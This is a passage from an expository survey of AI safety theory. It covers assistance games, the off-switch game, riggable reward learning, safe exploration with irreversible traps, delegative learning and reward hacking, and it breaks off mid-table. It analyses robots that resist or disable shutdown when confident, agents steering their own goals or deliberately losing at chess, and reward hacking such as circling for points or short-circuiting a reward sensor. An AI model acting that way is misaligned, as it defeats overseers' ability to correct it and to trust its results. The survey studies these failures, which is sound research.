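In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, a robot acts in the same environment as a person instead of only watching, and both try to maximise the person's reward. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), this shared reward function has a parameter $\theta$ that only the person observes. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it after each of the person's actions.

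The robot tries to satisfy the person's goal without adopting it. If Sam wants coffee, the robot should bring him a cup, not want coffee itself. The person also has a reason to teach the robot. Someone who wants the cups on the left-hand shelf might put the first one there slowly to show the robot, although it would be quicker to start on another chore. The person's best action therefore depends on what the robot currently believes, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning ignores this dependence.

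*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated assistance game in which the person's preference can differ from round to round. The person acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Regret measures how well the two do together, since the assistant can't respond well to unclear signals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that a system called AssistanceZero gave effective help in a large assistance game, set in Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

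### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action has value $U$ to the person, and switching off has value 0.

Suppose a robot is about to throw out a box of papers. Throwing them out is worth 10 if they are rubbish and −20 if the owner still needs them. If the robot is 70% sure that they are rubbish, throwing them out is worth $0.7\times10-0.3\times20=1$ on average. If it first asks an owner who never errs, it throws them out only if they are rubbish, which is worth $0.7\times10=7$ on average.

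| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 10% of the time | Asking is worthwhile if the owner errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 46% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | Never strictly better |

In general, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\},$$

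where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$. If the person is perfectly rational, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the person might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

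If the robot's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\Big]-|\mu|\Pr(\text{the person overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term is what the robot gains because the person is more likely to allow better actions, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person's decisions were as random as a power cut.

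The game also shows when an agent can't treat an uncertain reward as known. In an ordinary MDP, an agent that can never learn more about its reward loses nothing by replacing the reward with its mean. But the robot with the papers can ask. If it used the mean at 70% confidence, it would throw them out for an expected reward of 1, giving up the additional 6 it could gain by asking.

In the calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, not when it was as uncertain as possible. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many options.

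### When the robot misjudges the person

A robot can infer the wrong preferences from a person's behaviour if its model of that person is wrong. If it assumes that Sam doesn't care about the future, it will conclude from his resting that he prefers resting when sick, by 1.93. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods tacitly make this assumption. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that methods that assume optimal behaviour tolerate no error in that assumption, while methods that assume noisy choices tolerate many kinds of error.

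Researchers can also make the model of the person more realistic. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a reader who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Learning the whole model from data is harder. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 2019 attempt that ran into significant practical difficulties.

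Another objection is that the robot may have ruled out the true reward from the start. Suppose it believes that throwing out the papers is worth either 5 or 10, when the true value is −20. If the owner errs 5% of the time, the robot expects to lose by asking. Even if the owner stops it, the robot puts this down to error, because both values it considers are positive. It also thinks the owner is equally likely to stop it by mistake at 5 and at 10, so being stopped won't change its beliefs, however often it happens.

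If the robot gives a reward of −20 a probability of 5%, it asks first, and one objection raises that probability to 50%. A broad prior therefore helps, but only if it includes something close to the true reward. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes that the person and the robot share a known prior, and leaves open how the results depend on that prior.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes this objection further, arguing that the robot is uncertain about which utility function the person has but assumes that the person has one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that robots should allow for incomplete preferences, in which a person may rank neither of two options above the other.

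A robot's uncertainty about its goal can also run out. The LessWrong page *updated deference* argues that a robot told to defer because people know more about its goal would do even better to learn all it can from them and then stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

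Acting without asking is arguably harmless if the robot has learned the right goal. At 99% confidence, acting at once is worth 9.7 to the owner, compared with 8.9 for asking someone who errs 10% of the time. But the robot's confidence may come from a wrong model or a prior that excludes the truth, and that is when people most need the off switch. Even a robot that knows the owner's goal may have reason to ask, because the owner may know something about the papers that it doesn't.

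If only the robot can see that an action is safe, it may resist shutdown because it expects the owner to stop it by mistake. *The Oversight Game* cites 2025 work in which this can happen even when the robot has the right goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies a game of this kind and gives the robot a small set of separate utilities that guarantee it accepts correction. According to *The Oversight Game*, such guarantees do not require uncertainty about what people prefer.

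### Agents that steer what they learn

CIRL treats the person's reward function as fixed, so the robot can discover it but not change it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents whose own actions may affect which reward function they end up with. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal is easier to achieve and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor goal yields 1.

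A learning process assigns a probability $P(R\mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the environment $\mu$ determines the probabilities of the reward functions and the history only provides evidence about the environment:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

It is unriggable if the agent can't change the reward function it will learn on average. That is, at every point in the history, the expected value of

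$$\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

over the possible complete histories must be the same for every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is false:

| What the child believes about the parents | Type of process |
|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
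| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

In the second row, the parents may disagree, so the child's goal can depend on which parent the child asks. But the child can't predict the answers, and asking either parent gives a 50% chance of each goal. In the last row, the child chooses a goal by choosing which parent to ask.

A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child in the last row has to give up 1 to ask the mother. They still ask her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 they would get after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse whichever goal is right, because a banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a doctor gets 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under all the reward functions it might learn.

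An unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win for its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it gets a reward if its opponent wins. The chance of each goal stays at 50%, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and loses.

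Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small gridworld with a pile of money for the banker goal, a stethoscope for the doctor goal, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Without an answer, its goal remained an equal mixture of banker and doctor, and it could score 4.9 under that mixture by taking the money. Taking the money scored −0.1 under the doctor goal, while going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

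Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. An agent whose goal is whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now could write the note itself. Tampering achieves nothing if the goal is instead what the person would have written had nobody turned the agent on. In the gridworld, the default was to go straight to the mother, and an agent that used the answer she would have given under that default learned to fetch the stethoscope. The experiment treats the mother's answer as correct by definition, so it tests whether the agent can influence its goal but not whether that goal is good.

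This remedy conflicts with correcting agents as they run. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify during operation is almost certainly riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

An agent may also change the people it learns from. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems that learn a user's preferences might gradually shift them in commercially or politically useful directions, although it argues for this effect and does not measure it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. For a teaching program, the baseline might be a human tutor. A video recommender that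 shortens its users' attention spans would easily stay within the limits if the baseline were another recommender with the same effect.

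## Irreversible mistakes and safe exploration

A robot that throws out papers its owner still needs can learn from the owner's reaction, but it can't bring the papers back. Most of the algorithms discussed so far find out what an action does by trying it. This works only if the agent can still use what it has learned. It can't do that in a trap, because no later action recovers the value it lost by entering.

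### Two doors

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with two possible worlds. Both have a red door and a blue door, each of which locks behind the agent. In the first world, the red door leads to a reward of 0 at every later step and the blue door to a reward of 1. In the second world, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before it goes through a door.

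Suppose the agent opens the red door with probability $p$. Over $m$ steps, its expected regret is $pm$ in the first world and $(1-p)m$ in the second. These add up to $m$, so one of them is at least $m/2$, whatever $p$ is. Every policy therefore has linear regret in at least one of the worlds. More time doesn't help, because every action gives the same reward once the agent is inside a room.

### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

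In episodic algorithms such as UCBVI, the agent returns to a starting state after every $H$ steps. With episodes of 10 steps, an agent that opens the wrong door loses at most 10 units of reward, and it opens the other door in the next episode.

UCRL2 doesn't require resets, but its regret bound grows with the diameter of the MDP. The agent can't get from the bad room to the good one, so the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

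Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a less obvious way to assume the problem away. Some definitions of regret compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. Under these definitions, an agent in the bad room has no further regret, since no agent could do better from there. Kosoy adds that algorithms with guarantees on this kind of regret for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

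Leike defines a weaker condition than being able to return to every state. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows the worst possible policy for $t$ steps and then switches to the best one loses a share of value that goes to zero as $t$ grows. A robot that needs 50 steps to climb out of a ditch loses half its value if it plans 100 steps ahead, but only 0.5% if it plans 10,000 steps ahead. Recoverability is a mild condition if the agent's planning horizon grows over time, but a very demanding one if the discount factor is fixed, because the ditch would have to become easier to leave as time passes. Leike proves that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in recoverable environments, under some conditions on the discounting.

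Resets can also take place in the real world but take effort, as when a technician has to retrieve a drone after each crash. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) therefore judges algorithms by both their regret and the number of resets they use. It compares them with a policy that uses no resets, since none are available once the controller is in service.

### Knowing the reward or the map

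Now add a hall in front of the two doors, where the agent can stay for a reward of 0.5 per step.

In the first case, the agent knows the reward function but not the transitions. It knows that one room is worth 1 per step and the other 0, but not which door leads to which room. It loses 0.5 per step compared with the best policy if it stays in the hall, and the same on average if it picks a door at random. The regrets in the two worlds again add up to at least $m$, so knowing the reward function doesn't remove the trap.

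In the second case, the agent has a complete map, so it knows where each door leads and that neither room has an exit. It doesn't know the rooms' rewards, so it can't tell which room is the good one. The same calculation applies.

| What the agent knows | Can it tell which moves are irreversible? | Can it tell which rooms are bad? | Lowest regret it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | No | Yes | $m/2$ |
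| Transitions only | Yes | No | $m/2$ |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 0 |

When an agent can ask for help, having the map reduces how much help it needs. With the map, it can check whether each move leaves a route back, try all reversible moves freely, and ask only about the rest. For example, a building might have 20 rooms with 4 doors each, and two of those 80 doors might lock behind the robot. A robot with the map needs advice about only those two, while one that knows the rewards but has no map may have to treat all 80 as possible traps.

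### Curiosity and pessimism

An optimistic agent leaves the hall at once, because either door might lead to a reward of 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a result about agents that explore this thoroughly, whose value approaches the best still achievable in every computable environment. For any event, such an agent almost surely either causes it or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes so restricted that it can't destroy itself.

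The reason is that some environments change. No matter how many times a dangerous action has gone badly, there is a computable environment in which it has just become the best choice, so the agent has to keep testing it. If each test carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tests. The theorem excludes environments that offer nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent already receiving that much has little reason to explore. It also doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance.

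A pessimistic agent makes the opposite mistake. It values each door by the worst plausible outcome, which is 0, and stays in the hall forever. The minimax policy for rewards the agent can never see is cautious in the same way. Leike shows that a Bayesian agent can get stuck if it starts out nearly convinced that any departure from its current policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the current policy yields a little reward, the agent never departs from it and so never finds out that it was wrong. In a bandit problem, it could keep pulling any lever with a positive average reward.

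Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to let the mentor act when it expects to learn a lot from the result. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. In a simple environment with irreversible moves and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and earlier agents that explore everything.

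A mentor can also help a pessimistic agent out of the hall, and Cohen and Hutter (2020) combined pessimism with a mentor. But *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward guarantees in this line of work also measure performance from wherever the agent has ended up, without counting what it lost on the way.

### Delegating to an advisor

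Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning does count those losses. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to an advisor, who chooses the action while the agent observes the choice and its result. In the two-door problem, a single delegation is enough if the advisor knows which door is good.

The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the best achievable long-run value.
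- The advisor takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon>0$.

An advisor can meet both conditions and still perform badly. In a bandit problem, which has no traps, an advisor who pulls levers at random meets them. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have linear regret. To avoid this, the agent has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and use the reward function to decide which of those are good.

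The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each describes the transitions and the advisor's behaviour, and all share the same known reward function.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If not, delegate.
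4. Update the probabilities after each step, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

As long as the true hypothesis remains, the third step rules out traps, because the agent takes only actions that the advisor might take. The agent also learns from each delegation, because the hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do. Without the fourth step, a very unlikely hypothesis could force the agent to keep delegating. But with it, the agent could discard the true hypothesis, so the threshold has to be lower for longer horizons.

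With a horizon of $T=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, the total regret is of order $T^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $T^{1/4}$. For 100 million steps, this gives a regret of a million (1% of the maximum) and 100 delegations, but these figures leave out large factors. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and recoverable mistakes that each lose about 10 steps' worth of reward, the regret bound is below the most the agent could lose only when the horizon exceeds about 350 million steps. The result shows that an agent can learn in the presence of traps, but it doesn't show that the method is practical. The user also has to fix the horizon in advance.

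*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) extends the idea to corrupt states, where the advice and reward signal are no longer reliable. The proof treats all corrupt states as one inescapable state with a reward of 0. The agent then avoids them like any other trap, provided the advisor never enters one. Kosoy concedes that this is unrealistic for human advisors, because it assumes they can already avoid every catastrophe. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions a variant in which the agent can limit catastrophes that the advisor couldn't handle alone.

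### When the agent doesn't know the reward either

In Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward function, and the advisor knows both. This setup is a special case of an assistance game. The agent never sees a reward, so it can only infer what is good from how often the advisor chooses each action. The advisor therefore has to choose better actions more often, and by a wider margin when the difference in value is larger.

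Kosoy gives an example with three actions, where one leads to a trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1. For a horizon of a million steps, the advisor must have at most a roughly $e^{-10{,}000}$ probability of entering the trap at each step, but it only has to choose the good action about 1% more often than the useless one. Detecting this difference takes on the order of $1/0.01^2=10{,}000$ observations. The agent delegates about that many times, sees which action the advisor chooses most often, and takes that action from then on. It earns nearly the maximum, while the advisor alone earns about half.

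The regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $T^{3/4}$ when the agent knows the reward. For a million steps, these terms are 10,000 and about 32,000. The rate is better even though the agent knows less, because the advisor has to meet a stricter condition. Both rates are upper bounds, so they don't show that knowing the reward makes the problem harder.

The advisor also has to know the environment, since an advisor who can't tell safe actions from dangerous ones can't help. If the advisor has only beliefs about the environment, Kosoy proves the weaker guarantee that the agent eventually does as well as possible according to those beliefs, provided the agent is right to treat them as well calibrated.

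### Which environments the results cover

Commenters questioned both of Kosoy's posts. One argued that the advisor in the inverse variant always has some chance of entering a trap, so the agent must have linear regret. This would be true if the chance did not depend on the horizon. A fixed 0.1% chance of losing everything gives an expected loss of $0.001T$ over $T$ steps. Kosoy replied that both policies depend on the horizon and become more careful as it grows. If the chance shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, for instance, the expected loss is only $\sqrt T$.

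In a comment on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen argued that the result seems to cover only ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. One of the proofs assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state, and it discards any states the agent can't reach. Cohen objected that this might leave only a single state.

The objection is mistaken because being able to reach a state doesn't mean being able to leave it. In the two-door problem, the agent can reach both rooms but can't leave either, so the problem satisfies the proof's assumption without being ergodic. Kosoy's 2019 paper also opens with an example of an inescapable state. The results cover traps, but only in finite MDPs and with an advisor who avoids them.

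Cohen had better grounds for questioning the post's claim that standard regret bounds apply only to episodes, since the bound for UCRL2 covers a single long run. The 2019 paper corrects the claim, stating that most known bounds either use episodes or assume there are no traps.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent recognises possible traps by comparing a finite list of hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the similarity between situations instead. In its model, the payoff of each step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all payoffs. Even a 99.9% chance of surviving each step leaves only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The agent's total additional risk compared with that of the mentor it can ask for help,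 not just the average per step, therefore has to go to zero as the run gets longer.

The agent needs some way to transfer advice from one situation to another. Write $\mu(s,a)$ for the payoff of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ for the mentor's choice. The assumption, which they call local generalization, is

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

If the mentor has judged a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same decision should be almost as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk changes by at most $L=0.01$ per millimetre, the 0.1 mm difference adds at most 0.001 to it.

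This assumption alone is not enough. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Their agent predicts the mentor's action and asks the mentor unless it has seen the mentor choose that action in a sufficiently similar state.

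The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophes to earning reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. The algorithm is the same and never uses payoffs, so its guarantee holds simultaneously for all payoff functions that satisfy the similarity condition. The proof uses payoffs that represent transition probabilities to bound how far the states the agent visits can differ from those the mentor would visit.

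If $n$ numbers describe each state, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ after $T$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With one number, both are about 1% after 100 million steps. With ten, they are still about 43%, and reaching 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps.

| Agent | What it knows about the reward | What the advisor has to do | How well it eventually does |
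|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | The reward function | Avoid all traps and sometimes take a best action | As well as the best policy |
| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning | Only what the advisor's choices reveal | Almost never enter a trap and favour better actions | As well as the best policy |
| Mentee | Reward samples | Set a standard worth matching | At least as well as the mentor, from the agent's current position |
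| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Nothing | Follow a learnable policy that carries over to similar states | As well as the mentor |

A known reward function lets the agent do better than its advisor. Suppose an advisor avoids every staircase but otherwise wanders around the building. Kosoy's first agent learns which moves are safe and plans the shortest safe route, whereas the agent by Plaut and colleagues learns to wander safely.

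### Keeping a cost below a limit

Designers can also state a safety requirement directly. In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le\tau,$$

where $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy $\pi$. For example, a delivery robot might have a cost of 1 for any episode in which it breaks something, and a limit of $\tau=0.1$. The limit applies to the average. A robot that breaks something in one episode out of ten satisfies it, so a guarantee of "zero violations" doesn't mean that there are no accidents.

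If the agent knows the cost function and the transitions, it can find the best permitted policy before it acts. If it knows only the cost function, it may still exceed the cost limit. For example, a robot may know that breaking a vase has a cost of 1 but not that its wheels slip on the polished floor next to it.

If the agent sees an action's cost only after taking it, it has to take some high-cost actions to learn which ones they are. This is acceptable if the limit on cost applies only to the average over many episodes, because the agent can make up for early mistakes by being careful later.

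The hardest requirement is to stay below the limit in every episode, even while learning. If one of two corridors is full of vases and the robot doesn't know which, its first choice may be wrong, just as with the two doors. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, note that no agent can meet this requirement without prior information, so they assume the agent knows a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a margin $\kappa$.

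The margin allows the agent to experiment. Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 0.06 and the limit is 0.1. If the agent replaces the baseline with an untested policy with probability $q$, and this policy always incurs the maximum cost of 1, the expected cost is

$$0.06(1-q)+q.$$

This stays within the limit as long as $q$ is at most about 4%. If the baseline's cost were exactly 0.1, the agent couldn't try anything else until it had learned more.

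Smoothness can serve the same purpose. If the risk changes by at most 0.02 per metre and is 0.05 where the robot stands, it is at most 0.1 anywhere within 2.5 metres. The robot can measure the risk at the edge of this area and extend the area from there, though it still needs one safe place to start.

Huang and colleagues cite two earlier algorithms that use a safe baseline when the costs are unknown. One, from 2020, is given the transitions and has regret of order $K^{3/4}$ over $K$ episodes. The other, from 2021, reduces this to order $\sqrt K/\kappa$, ignoring factors for the size of the MDP. According to Plaut and colleagues, such guarantees also rely on resets and on the agent observing the costs. The guarantees therefore limit the harm in each episode but don't cover a robot that has only one attempt.

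### Safe exploration before the reward is known

Reward-free exploration seems to conflict with such limits, since the agent has to prepare for every reward function but may not try every policy. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, SWEET, knows the cost function and a safe baseline but sees no rewards while it explores:

1. Follow the baseline, estimate the transitions, and calculate how wrong the estimated value of each policy could be.
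2. Once the estimates for the baseline are accurate enough, permit every policy whose estimated cost plus possible error is within the limit.
3. Among the permitted policies, follow the one with the largest possible error, and update the estimates.
4. Stop when the possible error is small for all permitted policies.

This also gives the agent accurate estimates for policies it was never allowed to follow. It can mix a forbidden policy with the baseline so that the mixture is permitted. If the mixture contains 4% of the forbidden policy, SWEET's measure of possible error is at most 25 times as large for the forbidden policy as for the mixture, and more exploration can reduce both.

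The table shows the bounds on the number of exploration episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. $\Delta$ is the gap between the exploration limit and the lowest achievable cost, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest such gap across all limits the agent may later receive. The example again has 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and an error of 5% of the maximum reward, with $\Delta=\Delta_{\min}=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.04$.

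| When a limit applies | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $\dfrac{HS^2A}{\varepsilon^2}$ | 160 million |
| During exploration | $\dfrac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\Big(\dfrac1{\varepsilon^2}+\dfrac1{\kappa^2}\Big)$ | 41 billion |
| During exploration, with a different limit for the final policy | $\dfrac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\Big(\dfrac1{\varepsilon^2\Delta_{\min}^2}+\dfrac1{\kappa^2}\Big)$ | 1.6 trillion |

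The "nearly no additional" in the title means that the number of episodes grows with $S$, $A$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ in the same way with and without limits. The safety margins enter as separate factors, which are large when the limit is strict. With a limit of 0.1, $\Delta$ can't exceed 0.1, so the factor $1/\Delta^2$ is at least 100. A second version of SWEET handles large state spaces in which the agent has to learn the relevant features itself, and its bound also grows as the margins shrink.

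SWEET protects only against harms that the cost function covers. If the designers forgot to assign a cost to spilling paint, the robot has no reason to avoid spilling it. The robot may even seek out the paint, because SWEET favors the permitted policies whose results are most uncertain.

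## When the known reward is the wrong one

A robot may know its reward function perfectly and still spill paint because the function doesn't penalize spilling. More exploration won't help, because the function omits something the designers care about.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish three rewards. The intended reward measures what the designers want. The implemented reward, or proxy, is the function they write or train. The observed reward, or signal, is the number that reaches the agent.

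*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives examples in which the reward an agent receives differs from the intended one. In a boat-racing game, an agent scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Its points were a proxy that differed from the intended reward. In a hypothetical example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so the signal is wrong however good the proxy is.

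A regret bound compares the agent with the best policy for whichever reward function the theorem uses. That function is the proxy if the agent knows the reward function, or the mean of the reward signal if the agent learns from samples. In the boat game, an algorithm with lower regret would therefore start circling sooner.

The guarantee carries over to the intended reward if the proxy is close to it everywhere. If the two never differ by more than $c$ per step, their totals over $H$ steps differ by at most $cH$ for any policy. The best policy for the proxy then earns at most $2cH$ less intended reward than the best possible policy, which is 2 for 100 steps and $c=0.01$. But Everitt and Krakovna's examples all violate this condition, because the agent sees a high reward where the intended reward is low.

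### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might settle for an incomplete proxy if raising the proxy reward could never lower the intended reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this property. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the intended reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

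$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Two reward functions are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. One may still rank two policies equally while the other ranks one higher.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean:

| Intended reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A plan with a higher proxy total never cleans fewer rooms |
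| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores more than the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms really are worth more than one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom score more than the kitchen but are worth less |

The table covers only robots that make a definite choice for each room. If the robot can also choose at random, the first proxy becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time, and never cleans any other room, has a return of 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and an intended return of 1. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although the second does more useful work.

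The same thing happens in every MDP. Suppose the intended and proxy rewards are unhackable and neither gives all policies the same return. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both. An agent that follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise can achieve any return in between. For any other policy $\pi$, let $\alpha$ be the $\lambda$ that matches its intended return and $\beta$ the one that matches its proxy return. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, a mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them is better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other, so the rewards are hackable. Unhackability therefore requires $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

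For the robot that cleans only the kitchen, $\alpha=1/3$ and $\beta=0$. The halfway mixture cleans the whole house one time in six. Its proxy return is higher than the kitchen robot's (1/3 instead of 0), but its intended return is lower (1/2 instead of 1).

This argument assumes the agent can pick a plan at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose each action from the current state alone. Over all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't avoid this, because the set still contains small random variations in every direction.

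With a finite set of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that at least two policies differ in how often they take some action in some state. Suppose all rooms are worth 1 and the designer gradually lowers the proxy reward for the kitchen. Once it falls below zero, the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the attic and the kitchen, which reverses the intended order. At exactly zero the two plans tie, and no pair is in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove the general case in the same way, by moving from the intended reward towards one that reverses some pair of policies and stopping at a tie. This argument fails when policies can vary continuously, because other policies lie arbitrarily close to the tied ones, and some of them are already in the wrong order.

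Hackability alone is a weak warning, because the definition counts policies that an agent is very unlikely to find. A dishwashing robot's reward is technically hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite experiments from 2022 in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

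*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition for unhackability too restrictive. It argues that a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated reward functions and specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but applies it to only two policies: a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired proxy. If the best policy scores higher than the reference under the repaired proxy, it then scores at least as high as the reference under the true reward. This guarantee doesn't cover the policies an agent passes through while learning.

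### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A proxy can fail badly even when it differs from the intended reward in only one state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with three states, which we can picture as home, the airport and a holiday. A day at home is worth 0, a day at the airport −1 and a day on holiday 100. Someone at home who tries to get away succeeds on 1% of days. They then spend a day at the airport and a day on holiday before returning home.

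A traveller who always moves on completes this cycle in 102 days on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per day. The worst policy is to go to the airport and stay there, which earns −1 per day. Now suppose the proxy gives 5 for a day at the airport, because people there are usually about to go on holiday:

| Policy | Intended reward per day | Proxy reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Go on holiday whenever possible | 0.97 | 1.03 |
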